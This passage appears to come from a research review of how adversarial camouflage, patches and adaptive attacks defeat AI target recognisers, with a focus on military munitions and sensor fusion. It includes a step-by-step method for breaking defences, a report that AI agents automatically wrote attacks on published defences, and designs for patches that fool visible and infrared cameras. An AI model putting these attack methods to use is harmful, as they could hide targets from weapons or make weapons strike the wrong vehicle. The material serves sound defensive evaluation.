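None of these studies used a full-size vehicle, and only Liu and colleagues tested detectors that had defences. Nobody has tested the patch-removal defences from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark against these vehicle patterns, or trained a detector on the patterns and measured the result.

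The patterns often worked against detectors their designers had not used. The gradient-calibration camouflage reduced average precision on five other detectors from 90–98% to 6–28% in rendered images. R-PGA reduced the average over six detectors from 61.3% to 6.8%, but was much less effective against two large general-purpose models, GLIP (93.9% to 67.5%) and DINO (89.9% to 74.2%). This is encouraging but may not hold for every pattern. Liu and colleagues' camouflage reduced a detector also named DINO from 87.4% to 10.0%.

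The R-PGA team, three of whom had helped to design the gradient-calibration pattern, re-tested that pattern and found it much weaker outside the simulator. It left YOLOv3 with an average precision of 12.1% in the team's rendered images, but 56.2% on a scale model. The scale-model score varied widely with the light, from 23.5% in normal light to 63.5% in strong light and 81.5% in low light. With the R-PGA pattern, the score varied less, from 18.5% to 36.4%.

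Colour mattered just as much for the Voronoi patterns. When the researchers kept the layout but replaced the palette, the patterns worked no better than random ones. Changing a single colour usually did less harm, and the largest loss was about 17 points. Fading, mud or dusk might therefore weaken a uniform printed with such a pattern, but the study did not test printed cloth.

### From a model car to a moving weapon

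Lou and colleagues photographed their 1:24 scale model from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to photographing a real car from 5 to 12 metres. The rendered tests on cars covered distances of up to about 20 metres, but a munition may have to choose its target from much farther away. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* describes how distance blurs the pattern but also makes the car harder to detect. A test at 10 metres therefore cannot show which effect would dominate at 500 metres.

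Liu and colleagues placed their model vehicle on a turntable in front of a fixed camera, so the test left out vibration, motion blur and the growth of the target in the image as a weapon approaches. Faster R-CNN found the camouflaged model in 9.1% of frames, and every percentage in the test is a multiple of 1/88, which suggests a sample of only 88 frames. If the detections came from neighbouring angles, a weapon approaching from that side could track the vehicle steadily, but if they were scattered, the software might never confirm a track.

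The detectors tested are also stand-ins for the ones a weapon would use. Most were trained on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs, and the test vehicles were an Audi or a Chevrolet. A weapon's developer would train on military vehicles and might use an infrared camera, which may not register a printed colour pattern. An enemy would then have to design a new pattern for that sensor.

Like most research on attacks, these camouflage tests measured only whether an object could be hidden. They did not estimate how often camouflage, or a defence against it, would lead a weapon to strike the wrong vehicle.

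## Ensembles re-tested by attackers who know the defence

Most patch defences in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark became much less effective once the attacker knew how they worked. Researchers have tested ensembles this way since 2017. Those tests used small photographs and faint digital changes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a weapon would perform. The reasons for failure are more likely to apply to weapons, because people who design physical camouflage also use a model's gradients.

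### How an adaptive evaluation works

A standard test runs a fixed attack and counts the images that the model still gets right. A stronger attack might do more damage, so the score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If a model scores 60%, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Improved attacks reduced some ensembles' accuracy to zero, but lowered that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network only from 45.8% to 44.0%.

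Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, yet every defence lost a substantial part of its claimed accuracy. The re-tests needed only known techniques. They went roughly like this:

1. Read the paper and the source code to find the one or two components on which the defence depends, and any sign that the original attack was too weak.
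2. Write a loss function for the whole system that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
3. Make the gradients usable. If a component such as rounding has no useful gradient, substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but keep the real component when computing the answer. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many runs.
4. Run the attack until more steps and more starting points stop helping, then try a different kind of attack.
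5. Report how many attacked images the original defence still classifies correctly.

The third step deals with gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then gets stuck, and the model looks robust. One way to detect masking is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel. The attacker can then replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, one network still had 16% accuracy under an unlimited attack. This meant the attack was failing, so the researchers built a better one.

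### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They began with feature squeezing, which classifies an image three times: unaltered, with fewer colour levels, and after smoothing with a median filter. If the three outputs differ too much, the system flags the image as an attack. Reducing the colour levels removes faint changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes strong changes to a few, so together they should cover both kinds of change, whereas a single defence tends to handle one at the expense of the other. The developers of feature squeezing reported that it distinguished attacked images from clean ones with 99.74% accuracy, but the attacks they used were not designed to evade it.

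He and colleagues took the defence into account and found an undetected adversarial example for every image they attacked. They did the same for two other combinations. The table gives the average size of the change they needed, as a Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Combination | Images | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
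| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialist classifiers | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | | 2.50 |
| Three attack detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, beating the full feature-squeezing defence took a smaller change to the image than beating colour reduction, one of its parts, alone. An image that passes the combined check will usually fool the classifier on the reduced-colour version too, so the search against colour reduction alone had probably missed some smaller changes. Even a re-test therefore gives only an upper limit on a defence's strength, because a better search might find a smaller change that works.

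The specialist ensemble had one classifier for all ten digits and twenty specialists that each knew only some of them. Its developers hoped that no single change to an image could fool them all. To test this, He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random and altered the image until the general classifier and every specialist that knew that digit agreed on it. They succeeded every time, with changes 81% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The result matters for false targets because a weapon's designer might well require a unanimous vote before a strike.

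The third combination joined three detectors that different teams had designed, and raised an alarm if any of them did. He and colleagues suggest that combining them added little because attacks transfer between detectors. Their figures only partly support this explanation. Attacks built on one detector fooled another 92% or 96% of the time in two of the six pairings, but 18% to 51% of the time in the other four. The attack on the combination also did not need to transfer, because it targeted all three detectors from the start.

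### Ensembles trained to disagree

If shared weaknesses are the problem, a natural remedy is to train the members to have different ones. Pang and colleagues tried this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). All members should give the correct class the highest probability, but they should spread the remaining probability differently. The method takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scales them to a vector of length 1, and puts these vectors side by side in a matrix M. It then measures diversity as

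D = det(MᵀM)

For two members, D equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity of their vectors. D is 0 if both members give "car" as the most likely mistake for a truck and also match on every other class, and 1 if they assign probability to entirely different mistakes. Training rewards both accuracy and a high D, in the hope that a change that pushes one member towards "car" will not push the others the same way.

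Pang and colleagues reported that their ensemble had 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that at a budget of 0.02 the ensemble appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained model, which was unlikely, and that the original attacks had run for only ten steps. They therefore began by running the same kind of attack more thoroughly.

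| Successive changes to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

A different attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. The defence had not masked its gradients, and most of the claimed robustness came from stopping the attack too early.

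Verma and Swami (2019) based an ensemble on error-correcting codes. Each member divides the ten classes into two groups in a different way and predicts which group the image belongs to. The predictions form a code word, and the system chooses the class with the nearest code word, so a few wrong predictions should not change the result. Verma and Swami reported 57% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure should have been a warning, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every pixel mid-grey, leaving nothing to recognise.

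Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a series of mathematical operations that made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed those operations from the attack's calculation, accuracy fell below 20%. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five starting points, which brought accuracy below 5%.

*EMPIR* (2020), by Sen and colleagues, combines networks that store numbers with different precision. For CIFAR-10, one network has full precision, one has 4-bit weights and 2-bit internal signals, and one uses 2 bits for both. A majority vote of the three decides the class. This would suit a munition's small computer, because the two extra networks add less than a fifth to the memory needed for weights, assuming full-precision weights take 32 bits and the networks are otherwise the same size.

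Sen and colleagues reported 13.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps on the average of the three models' outputs, which reduced robust accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of 0.031. They had expected to need a better attack, because fooling the average does not guarantee changing the majority vote, but their first attempt was enough.

### A new attempt in 2024

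Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) builds an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions all at once, and small classifiers attached to different layers score the classes. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores so that one overconfident layer cannot decide the answer. It subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of that classifier's scores, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest that any classifier still gives it, and uses the third-highest remaining score for each class.

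The design needs only one pass through the network and no adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100. They showed that when an attack altered a blank image until the network recognised a cat, cat-like shapes appeared. This often happens with robust networks, so it seemed to rule out gradient masking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. They trained the defence with its public code, plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. To test the original attack, they also retrained the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example within reach. The attack found only 60% of these examples.

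The table shows how their own attack improved on AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
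| Better of this and a second adaptive attack, image by image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues improved their attack on CIFAR-10 more by replacing CrossMax while designing it than by any other single change. The altered images also fooled the real defence with CrossMax in place, so CrossMax had hidden the weakness without removing it. They tested 100 images from each dataset. They could not test the versions that Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined with adversarial training, because neither the models nor the training code was public.

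Fort discovered a bug in the first version of the re-test that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but less completely. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. Anyone testing a weapon's software would need a similar safeguard, because a faulty attack can make a defence look worse than it is.

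### What an ensemble adds to adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues observe that adversarial training is the only empirical approach, meaning one without a proof, that has survived such re-tests. Recent ensembles therefore often consist of adversarially trained members. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, working at China's National University of Defense Technology, train three members that learn from one another's disagreements. If two members disagree about an image, the third may decide the ensemble's answer. When training the third member, the method therefore multiplies part of the loss for each image by

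exp(μ · |p₁ − p₂|)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct class, and μ sets the strength of the effect. With μ = 5, the factor is 1 if the two agree exactly, but about 20 if one gives 90% and the other 30%.

Li and colleagues compared their method with several earlier ones, all combined with adversarial training. Two of the earlier methods try to separate the members' weaknesses more directly than Pang and colleagues did. DVERGE (2020) identifies the brittle features that each member relies on and trains the members to rely on different ones. TRS (2021) pushes the members' gradients towards right angles to each other and makes each member's output change more smoothly. The table gives results for three small networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255.

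| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' diversity training | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| Joint adversarial training, nothing added | 85.5% | 56.4% | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

With adversarial training, Pang and colleagues' ensemble scored well above the 0% of the earlier re-test. But three networks trained jointly on attacks against their average output, with nothing done to make them differ, did better under PGD than all three older methods for promoting diversity. This was not a controlled comparison, because other training settings also differed, but it gives little reason to credit the diversity methods with the remaining robustness.

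The benefit of using three networks instead of one is harder to judge, because Li and colleagues compare ensembles only with other ensembles. Ahmed and colleagues tested a single adversarially trained network of a different design on the same dataset, with nearly the same budget, and it scored 51.6% under ten-step PGD. The difference of about eight points is a rough guide at best, since the networks and training also differ. Using four networks, or three of different depths, helped little, raising the AutoAttack score of Li and colleagues' method only to about 53%. The best single network on RobustBench reaches 73.7%, although it was trained on far more data.

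Part of the gain may also come from gradient masking. Li and colleagues report that raising μ improved accuracy under PGD but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack and another strong attack. A real gain in robustness should help against strong attacks as well as weak ones. Li and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for their ensemble, so 51.8% is another upper limit.

An ensemble of three equal networks needs about three times the computation and memory of one. Li and colleagues trained theirs on a desktop graphics card and give no timings for the small processors that aircraft carry. The largest compressed radar network that Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested needed about 0.2 milliseconds per image and 12.5 megabytes. As a rough estimate, three run in succession would need about 0.6 milliseconds and 37.5 megabytes, which should be practical for a classifier that works on cropped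 images of single vehicles.

Detectors that search whole scenes need more computation. If a munition's computer can run one detector on 30 frames a second, it can run three on only 10. At 50 metres per second, the munition would then travel 5 metres between frames instead of 1.7, and its tracking software would have fewer frames in which to confirm a target. A designer could instead use the same computation for one larger adversarially trained network, so a fair test of an ensemble would compare it with such a network.

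Another option is to store several models and choose one at random for each image, which takes more memory but hardly any extra computation. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with up to six models, giving the attacker the gradient of whichever model answered. The attacks generally succeeded, and adversarial training delayed this only slightly. Random choice can also mislead testers. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), ordinary PGD easily fooled a defence that chose at random among similar networks, but had trouble when the networks were diverse unless it averaged their gradients.

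### Attacks written by AI agents

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. Two of them later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can do so. It contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. An agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half the accuracy on the originals.

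In the first results, from March 2025, the most successful agent on published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It worked in four stages, and the numbers show where it failed:

| Stage | Defences that passed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

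Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. The survival of these defences is therefore not evidence that they were robust.

In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences on its own. Several agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. In the first version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which may have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking one implementation does not prove that the defence fails in its best form.

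AI agents have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so the 37% probably understates what they can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should, as a minimum, face such automated attacks. It did not test image recognisers, but the agents had a similar task, which was to improve an attack, measure the result and try again.

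This could shorten the useful life of a defence. A munition may sit in a depot for years with its original model while the agents available to an enemy keep improving. The developer can run the same agents against the weapon's software first, but later agents might find weaknesses that these miss. Regular re-tests would help only if the owner can also install new models in weapons already in stock. But an agent needs code and a model to work on, and a weapon's owner keeps these secret, whereas anyone can download them for a published defence.

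### How much protection secrecy gives

Many engineers would respond to these re-tests that an enemy rarely has the model. Ahmed and colleagues call white-box attacks mostly impractical outside the laboratory and say ordinary computer security protects against them better. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, agree that such attacks are unrealistic against most systems, but also measured what an attacker can achieve without the model.

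The study tested nine attacks on 181 public models. Each attack was built on a substitute model and relied on transferring to the target. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the target models misclassified. The defended models come from RobustBench, and the defended substitute is the one with middling robustness.

| Target models | No attack | Ordinary substitute, average attack | Ordinary substitute, best attack | Defended substitute, average attack | Defended substitute, best attack |
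|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0 | 77.4 | 98.4 | 26.8 | 91.9 |
| Defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 21.3 | 29.5 |

Secrecy gave ordinary models almost no protection, since the best attack fooled them on 98.4% of images. It protected defended models much more, and they still classified 70.5% of images correctly under the best attack. Mądry and colleagues' network gets only 44.0% right when the attacker knows it completely. Earlier studies of transfer had overestimated the benefit of secrecy because they used only ordinary substitute models. The best attack added 17.2 percentage points of error with a defended substitute, compared with 4.6 with an ordinary one.

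These substitutes had usually been trained on the same images as their targets. An enemy would not have the weapon's training data, which should make transfer less reliable. But an army can photograph its own vehicles from every side, in any weather, and may have better data on them than the weapon's developer does. The radar evidence suggests weaker transfer. In the SMGAA tests, three scatterers designed for one network fooled a different one only about a quarter of the time, but those were ordinary networks, and each design worked from a single known angle.

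Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether the owner should hide the fact that a model has a defence. In their game-theoretic analysis, an attacker who knew this fact gained at most 1.04 percentage points, and in 7 of 18 cases gained nothing. They take this as a sign that openness can harm security. For a weapon, the small size of the gain seems more important. An army could tell legal reviewers or allies that its recogniser has had adversarial training without helping an attacker much, as long as it kept the model itself secret.

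Keeping the defence secret is harder for a munition than for an online service, because the munition carries its model into enemy territory and may land without exploding. Armies do recover each other's equipment. In 2011, for example, Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone largely intact. Encryption or tamper-resistant chips can make it slow and costly to extract a working model from captured equipment, but they cannot make it impossible, because the weapon has to decrypt its model to use it.

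If an enemy extracts the models from one weapon, every munition that carries the same software is exposed. An ensemble offers no extra protection, because all its members are in the same weapon. The owner could switch to reserve models, but if these had only ordinary training, attacks designed for the captured model would probably work on many of them too. A developer should therefore measure robust accuracy under both transfer attacks and white-box adaptive attacks. The difference is roughly how much robust accuracy the owner would lose once the enemy captured the first intact weapon.

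## Laboratory tests of systems with several sensors

All members of an ensemble usually use the same camera, so one pattern can fool them together. If a system combines different kinds of sensor, an enemy needs an object that looks wrong in, say, both visible light and infrared. The earlier calculations of error rates for fusion rules assumed that an attack on sensor A leaves sensor B's error rate unchanged. Some researchers have tested this by altering one sensor's data and measuring whether the other sensor keeps the result correct. Others have designed a single object or patch to disturb both sensors. Most of the tests come from research on self-driving cars and surveillance cameras, and one comes from a small uncrewed ship.

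### Attacks on one sensor of a fused detector

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues compared detectors that use a camera, a lidar or both. They based all of them on the YOLOv4 detector and converted the lidar's points into a depth map aligned with the camera image. Their early-fusion detector stacks the colour and depth data into one input. Their late-fusion detector processes each sensor's data in a separate branch and joins the results shortly before the final layers predict the bounding boxes.

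In this "late" design, one network still weighs both sets of features, so there is no separate decision for each sensor. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about rules that combine separate decisions, such as "either suffices" or "both must agree".

Without an attack, early fusion reached a mean average precision of 36.1% on 202 scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, and late fusion reached 35.0%. The camera-only detector scored 32.2% and the lidar-only detector 23.8%. Wang and colleagues then attacked one sensor at a time with PGD, shifting either pixel values or the positions of lidar points. One version of the attack could change the whole input, while another could change only the areas inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do with paint.

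Before adversarial training, both fused detectors withstood these attacks better than the single-sensor ones. The advantage was large when the attack changed the whole image, especially for early fusion, and when it moved lidar points. It was smaller when the attack changed only the cars' pixels.

Adversarial training removed much of this advantage. After training, the fused detectors were hardly better than the camera-only detector against attacks on the cars' pixels. Wang and colleagues still conclude that fusion is more robust before and after training, but their results support this only weakly for the camera attack that most resembles a physical one.

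Training against changes to the whole image did the most harm. It lowered early fusion's score on clean Waymo scenes from 36.1% to 20.0%, and made the detector less robust even to the attack it had trained on, except when the changes were so large that every detector failed. The trained detectors drew oversized boxes around cars, which would matter for a weapon that aims at the centre of the box. Training on camera attacks also weakened the detectors against lidar attacks, and training on lidar attacks usually weakened them against camera attacks. A network that learns to rely less on one sensor may rely more on the other, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

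As a remedy, Kim and Ghosh proposed in 2019 to disturb both sensors during training so that the network learns to cope when either fails, but they tested this only with random noise. Wang and colleagues used PGD attacks instead and found that the method helped a little. Early fusion became somewhat more robust against attacks on the whole image or all lidar points, but every detector trained this way became less robust against lidar attacks confined to cars. Training with attacks confined to cars nearly always gave the best results, even when the test attack covered the whole input.

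The table shows what each kind of training cost on clean images from KITTI, another public driving dataset. The figures are mean average precision.

| Detector | No adversarial training | Camera attacks, whole image | Camera attacks, cars only | Attacks on both sensors, whole input | Attacks on both sensors, cars only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 44.1% | 34.6% | 38.0% | | |
| Early fusion | 47.8% | 41.1% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 44.6% |
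| Late fusion | 45.0% | 40.3% | 42.2% | 40.5% | 42.8% |

Even after the form of adversarial training that takes the least computation, early fusion lost most of the accuracy that the lidar had added. The training method may partly explain why robustness improved so little. To save time, Wang and colleagues trained against an attack that takes a single large step, and Mądry and colleagues had found that such training can fail against PGD. Training against a stronger attack might have produced a better defence.

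### One object that disturbs both sensors

Those experiments changed one sensor's data and left the other's untouched, which a real object cannot do. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated an object on the roof of a car and calculated how both a camera and a lidar would record it. They adjusted its shape and colours until a detector missed the car or reported cars that did not exist. The object could be up to 1.6 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre high, and the same object had to work on every car in a dataset.

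The target was MMF, a detector that extracts features from each sensor's data, projects the camera features into three-dimensional space and merges them with the lidar features. The table gives results on XENITH, a set of 77,818 vehicle views that self-driving cars recorded in North American cities. For the rows marked "lidar" and "camera", the researchers optimised the object against only the named sensor, but both sensors still recorded it.

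| Detector | Sensor that the object was designed to mislead | Car missed | False car reported | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 23.8% | 10.7% | 32.6% |
| Camera and lidar | None (random object) | 5.1% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 9.5% | 6.2% | 15.3% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 42.8% | 10.8% | 49.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% |

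Adding a camera protected the detector from an object designed to mislead the lidar, but exposed it to one designed to mislead the camera. Misleading the camera alone worked almost as well as misleading both sensors, which is the imbalance that in theory is a risk of early fusion. An enemy who could choose the object would therefore have done better against the fused detector than against the lidar-only one. On KITTI, however, the two detectors missed nearly equal shares of cars, 32.8% for the fused detector and 31.9% for the lidar-only one.

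These rates may overstate how often the car disappeared altogether. Tu and colleagues counted a car as missed unless the detector's box overlapped closely with the true one, so some misses could be badly placed boxes. An object designed on one dataset was much less effective on the other. The KITTI object caused an error for 16.9% of XENITH cars, compared with 49.8% for the object designed on XENITH and 9.2% for a random one.

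Adversarial training worked much better in Tu and colleagues' experiments than in Wang and colleagues'. Tu and colleagues kept updating a single roof object while the detector trained on it, and added layers that smooth the camera features inside the network. The share of missed cars fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, below the rate that a random object had caused before training. Average precision on clean scenes fell only from 84.6% to 84.0%. Training probably worked better because the detector had to learn to handle only one kind of object on a roof, whereas Wang and colleagues' harshest training allowed changes to every pixel. Tu and colleagues warn that their defence may not work against other kinds of attack.

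The defence was less successful against false cars, whose rate fell from 11.8% to 7.5%. If the 4.2% rate with a random object is the baseline, training removed a little over half of the attack's effect. The remaining errors come partly from how the software matches data from the two sensors. In a camera image, an object on a roof can appear a few pixels away from something far behind it. If the match is slightly off, the software attaches the roof object's features to distant lidar points and reports a car there.

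Timing makes such mismatches more likely, because a camera takes its picture in an instant while a lidar needs time to sweep the scene. If a sweep takes a tenth of a second, a munition flying at 50 metres per second moves 5 metres during it. Its software would have to correct for that movement precisely, or it could assign features from a decoy to a civilian vehicle further along the line of sight.

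Tu and colleagues' object existed only in simulation. Cao and colleagues had earlier designed objects to attack camera-lidar systems through shape alone. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), they reported success rates above 90% and used real sensors to record 3D-printed versions.

### Patches for visible and infrared cameras

A visible-light camera paired with a thermal infrared one is closer to what military drones carry. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes this pair as the predominant design for drones, self-driving cars and round-the-clock surveillance. A patch made for one camera usually fails against the other, because printed colours barely show in a thermal image and heat does not show in a visible-light one.

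Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, got round this by using the outline of the patch, which both cameras record. They cut patches from white insulating material, which stands out against clothing in visible light and against body heat in infrared. An algorithm adjusted the outlines of two patches on each person. At every step it scored a shape by its effect on whichever detector the shape fooled less, so a shape could not succeed by fooling only the easier detector.

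In digital tests on 120 pairs of images, both detectors missed the person in 73.3% of cases when both were YOLOv3 and 69.2% when both were Faster R-CNN. Circles, squares, rectangles and triangles of the same size in the same places had an average rate of 5.2%. The shape therefore mattered much more than the covered area. In a longer version of the study, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) also let the algorithm choose the position, which raised the rate against YOLOv3 to 83.3%. Across six detectors, the rates ranged from 67.5% to 83.3%.

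The researchers also attached physical patches to a person and recorded about 200 video frames in each setting. Both detectors missed the person in 73.5% of frames from 4 metres in front and 71.0% from 6 metres. The rate was lower from the side (67.0% at 15° and 46.5% at 30°) and outdoors (57.0%). This is unusually direct evidence that one physical pattern can fool two kinds of sensor at once, although a drone's sensors would be much farther away and overhead.

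Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, attacked vehicle detectors with a coloured pattern backed by cooling material. In the physical test, the infrared detector failed every time and the visible one failed 87.5% of the time. They do not report how often both failed together, but if they tested both cameras at the same moments, that figure must also be 87.5%. When viewed from 30° to one side, the visible detector failed only half the time.

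The table compares the results. "Both fooled" means that neither detector found the target.

| Test | Visible detector fooled | Infrared detector fooled | Both fooled | Both fooled after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, digital, YOLOv3 | Not reported | Not reported | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, physical, frontal view | Not reported | Not reported | 73.5% | Not tested |
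| Hu and Shi, digital, YOLOv3 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 68.3% |
| Hu and Shi, physical, YOLOv3 | 87.5% | 100% | Not reported | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, simulated, YOLOv5 | 64.2% | 76.8% | Unclear | Not reported |
| Huang and colleagues, simulated, YOLOv11 | 61.0% | 78.4% | Unclear | Not reported |

Hu and Shi's digital rate for both detectors is higher than their rate for the visible-light detector because they used different datasets for the two tests.

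Adversarial training helped in both studies that tried it, but the patches still defeated each detector in at least half of the cases. After Hu and Shi trained on a mixture of five attacked images for every clean one, the attack needed about 400 attempts per image on average instead of 43. Both studies let the attacker see the detector's confidence after each attempt, so their results apply better to an enemy who has captured a weapon than to one who has not.

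Hu and Shi also tried a defence that is given the patch's exact location and fills in the area from its surroundings. A real defence would have to find the patch first. Both detectors still missed the vehicle 33.7% of the time. The choice of detector made a larger difference than adversarial training did. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 50.0% of the time against DETR, a transformer-based detector, and at least 85% of the time against each of the five other designs.

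### How much weather and temperature matter

Patches that rely on insulation or cooling depend on the temperature of the target and the air. MEC-Patch instead relies on emissivity, the share of the maximum possible heat radiation that a material gives off at a given temperature. The power that a surface emits per square metre is

j = e · σ · T⁴

where e is the emissivity, σ is a physical constant and T is the absolute temperature. If two materials have emissivities of 0.90 and 0.15, the first emits six times as much as the second at any shared temperature. A patch made of both should therefore keep its pattern in an infrared image on warm and cold days.

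Huang and colleagues tested the attack in simulation, with patches covering up to 30% of a target's bounding box. Across scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, it succeeded 53.5% to 59.0% of the time, depending on the detector. In the same scenes, an earlier patch by Wei and colleagues succeeded 15.2% to 21.4% of the time, and a random patch about 1%.

The formula leaves out reflected heat, however. An opaque surface that emits little reflects most of the heat radiation that reaches it from its surroundings:

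total = e · σ · T⁴ + (1 − e) · σ · Tₛ⁴

where Tₛ is the temperature of the surroundings. Suppose a vehicle's surface is at 20°C and the surroundings are at 10°C. The first material then sends about 412 watts per square metre towards the camera and the second about 372, a difference of 11% instead of a factor of six. If everything is at the same temperature, the pattern disappears. It stands out better when the surface reflects a cold, clear sky. Huang and colleagues mention reflections but assume that a target's own radiation dominates when it is warmer than its surroundings. The example shows that this need not hold for a material with low emissivity, so the simulated success rates may be too high for some weather.

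Their main figures also need careful reading. On DroneVehicle, a set of drone images of vehicles, they report that the attack succeeded against YOLOv5 77.7% of the time for the visible and infrared cameras together. When they tested each camera separately, the rate was 64.2% for visible and 76.8% for infrared. The two detectors cannot both fail more often than the more robust one fails alone, so 77.7% is not the rate at which both failed unless the two tests used different conditions.

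### What separate detectors reveal about fusion

All three of these visible-infrared studies ran one detector on the visible image and another on the infrared image, and none attacked a detector that merges both images inside one network. Huang and colleagues write about multimodal detectors, but they attacked standard YOLO and Faster R-CNN models. A merged network might detect a mismatch between the two images, or it might depend too heavily on one of them, as MMF did on the camera.

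The results do apply to late fusion with a simple rule. Given MEC-Patch's separate rates against YOLOv5, the target would escape 41.0% to 64.2% of the time if detection by either camera were enough (49.3% if the failures were independent), and at least 76.8% of the time if both cameras had to agree. A second camera therefore still helps a weapon's owner find hidden vehicles, but much less than it would if the patch affected only one camera.

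These three studies measured only whether people or vehicles went undetected. Assessing a weapon that strikes only when both cameras agree would require evidence on the opposite error, in which a patch makes a civilian car look like a military vehicle in both images. This error could be harder to cause, because the two false detections would have to match in class and position.

### Cross-checks on an uncrewed ship

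In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) report the strongest results in favour of several sensors. They collected data with an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth, England, and built a system that compares data from a camera, a radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. They call the approach Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR).

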